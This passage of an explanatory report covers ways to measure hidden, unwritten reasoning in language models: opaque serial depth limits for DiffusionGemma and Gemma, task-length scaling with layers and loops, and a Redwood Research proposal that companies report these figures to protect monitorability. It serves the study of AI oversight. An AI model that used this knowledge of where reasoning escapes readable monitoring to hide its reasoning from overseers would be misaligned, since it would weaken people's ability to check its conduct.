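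The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many words together and refines them over repeated passes, carrying some hidden vectors along beside the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper limit on its depth of 608,016 if the information passed between steps is judged unreadable and 23,571 if it is judged readable. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the limit for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model, which is 21,235.

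These figures also depend on how they are calculated. They are upper limits, because a better arrangement of the same operations might be shallower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a limit of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B by hand, but their automatic tool gave 14,856, about 27% more. If one company used the tool and another worked by hand, two identical models could appear to differ by that much. Some designs also get a misleadingly high figure. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the unusual depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to long sequences of operations that involve very little computation, and regard this as a flaw in their definition.

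### Task length without written reasoning

A model's depth limits its hidden reasoning but does not show how well the model uses that depth. A more direct measure is the length of task the model can complete without written reasoning. Researchers define a task's length as the time it takes a person, have the model answer immediately, and find the length at which it succeeds half the time.

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to many models. One of its estimates is that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do. If that ratio is constant, task length grows as the number of layers to the power 2.64 (log 2 / log 1.3).

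| Increase in layers | Predicted increase in task length |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 times | 6.2 times |
| 3 times | 18 times |

Doubling the number of layers would then allow a model that could handle three-minute tasks to handle tasks of about 19 minutes, roughly six times as long.

However, the estimate comes from comparing open models that differ in more than their number of layers. Deeper models usually have more parameters, for example, so some of the effect attributed to depth may come from size. One of the researchers has said that the experiments had several confounders and that the exact number is uncertain. A small error in the estimate would also change the result considerably. If doubling the task length took 1.5 times the layers instead of 1.3, doubling the layers would multiply the task length by only 3.3.

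Loops probably add less than new layers do. In experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues, running a block twice helped text prediction about as much as having 1.38 different blocks. If the same ratio applied here, two loops would multiply the task length by about 2.3 instead of 6.2. Nobody has tested whether it does, and a task that needs many sequential steps might benefit more from loops than ordinary text does.

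OpenAI's system card charts this measure for math competition problems, based on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Astra's result is about 30 minutes, while one outside commentator would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on its general ability. By the 1.3 rule, that gap would correspond to about 1.6 to 2 times as many layers, which fits Pachocki's statement well. But the expected range is an informal guess, and the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Better pretraining could also produce the same gap without any change in depth.

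### Redwood's reporting proposal

Redwood Research, the AI safety organization behind Sheffield and colleagues' paper, has proposed that companies report this kind of information regularly. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, recommends opaque serial depth as the basic measure. A model's ability without written reasoning could supplement or replace that measure.

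The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, but they might not need to inspect the architecture. Interviews with employees, and a way for employees to report false statements, might be enough. Redwood Research suggests expressing each model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. This would protect trade secrets and avoid the problem with Pachocki's comparison, which uses a model of unknown depth.

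Redwood Research suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability, using a combined score over many tests. Suppose that in past models a 10-point rise in the overall score usually came with a 6-point rise in the score without written reasoning. If a new design raised both scores by 10 points, it would have improved hidden reasoning more than the trend predicts. If the overall score rose by 10 and the score without written reasoning rose by 6, general progress would be enough to explain the gain, even if the model used loops.

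Such reports would also improve the argument from adoption. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research compute and staff goes to designs that allow more hidden reasoning, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. If a company invested heavily in latent reasoning but released only models that reason in text, outsiders could ask whether the method had failed or the company had held it back.

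Depth and task length show how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, but not how much worse it would perform if its reasoning had to be readable. To show that, companies would also have to publish the scores of readable and latent versions trained on the same data with the same budget. They could use smaller prototypes, without releasing a latent model to the public.
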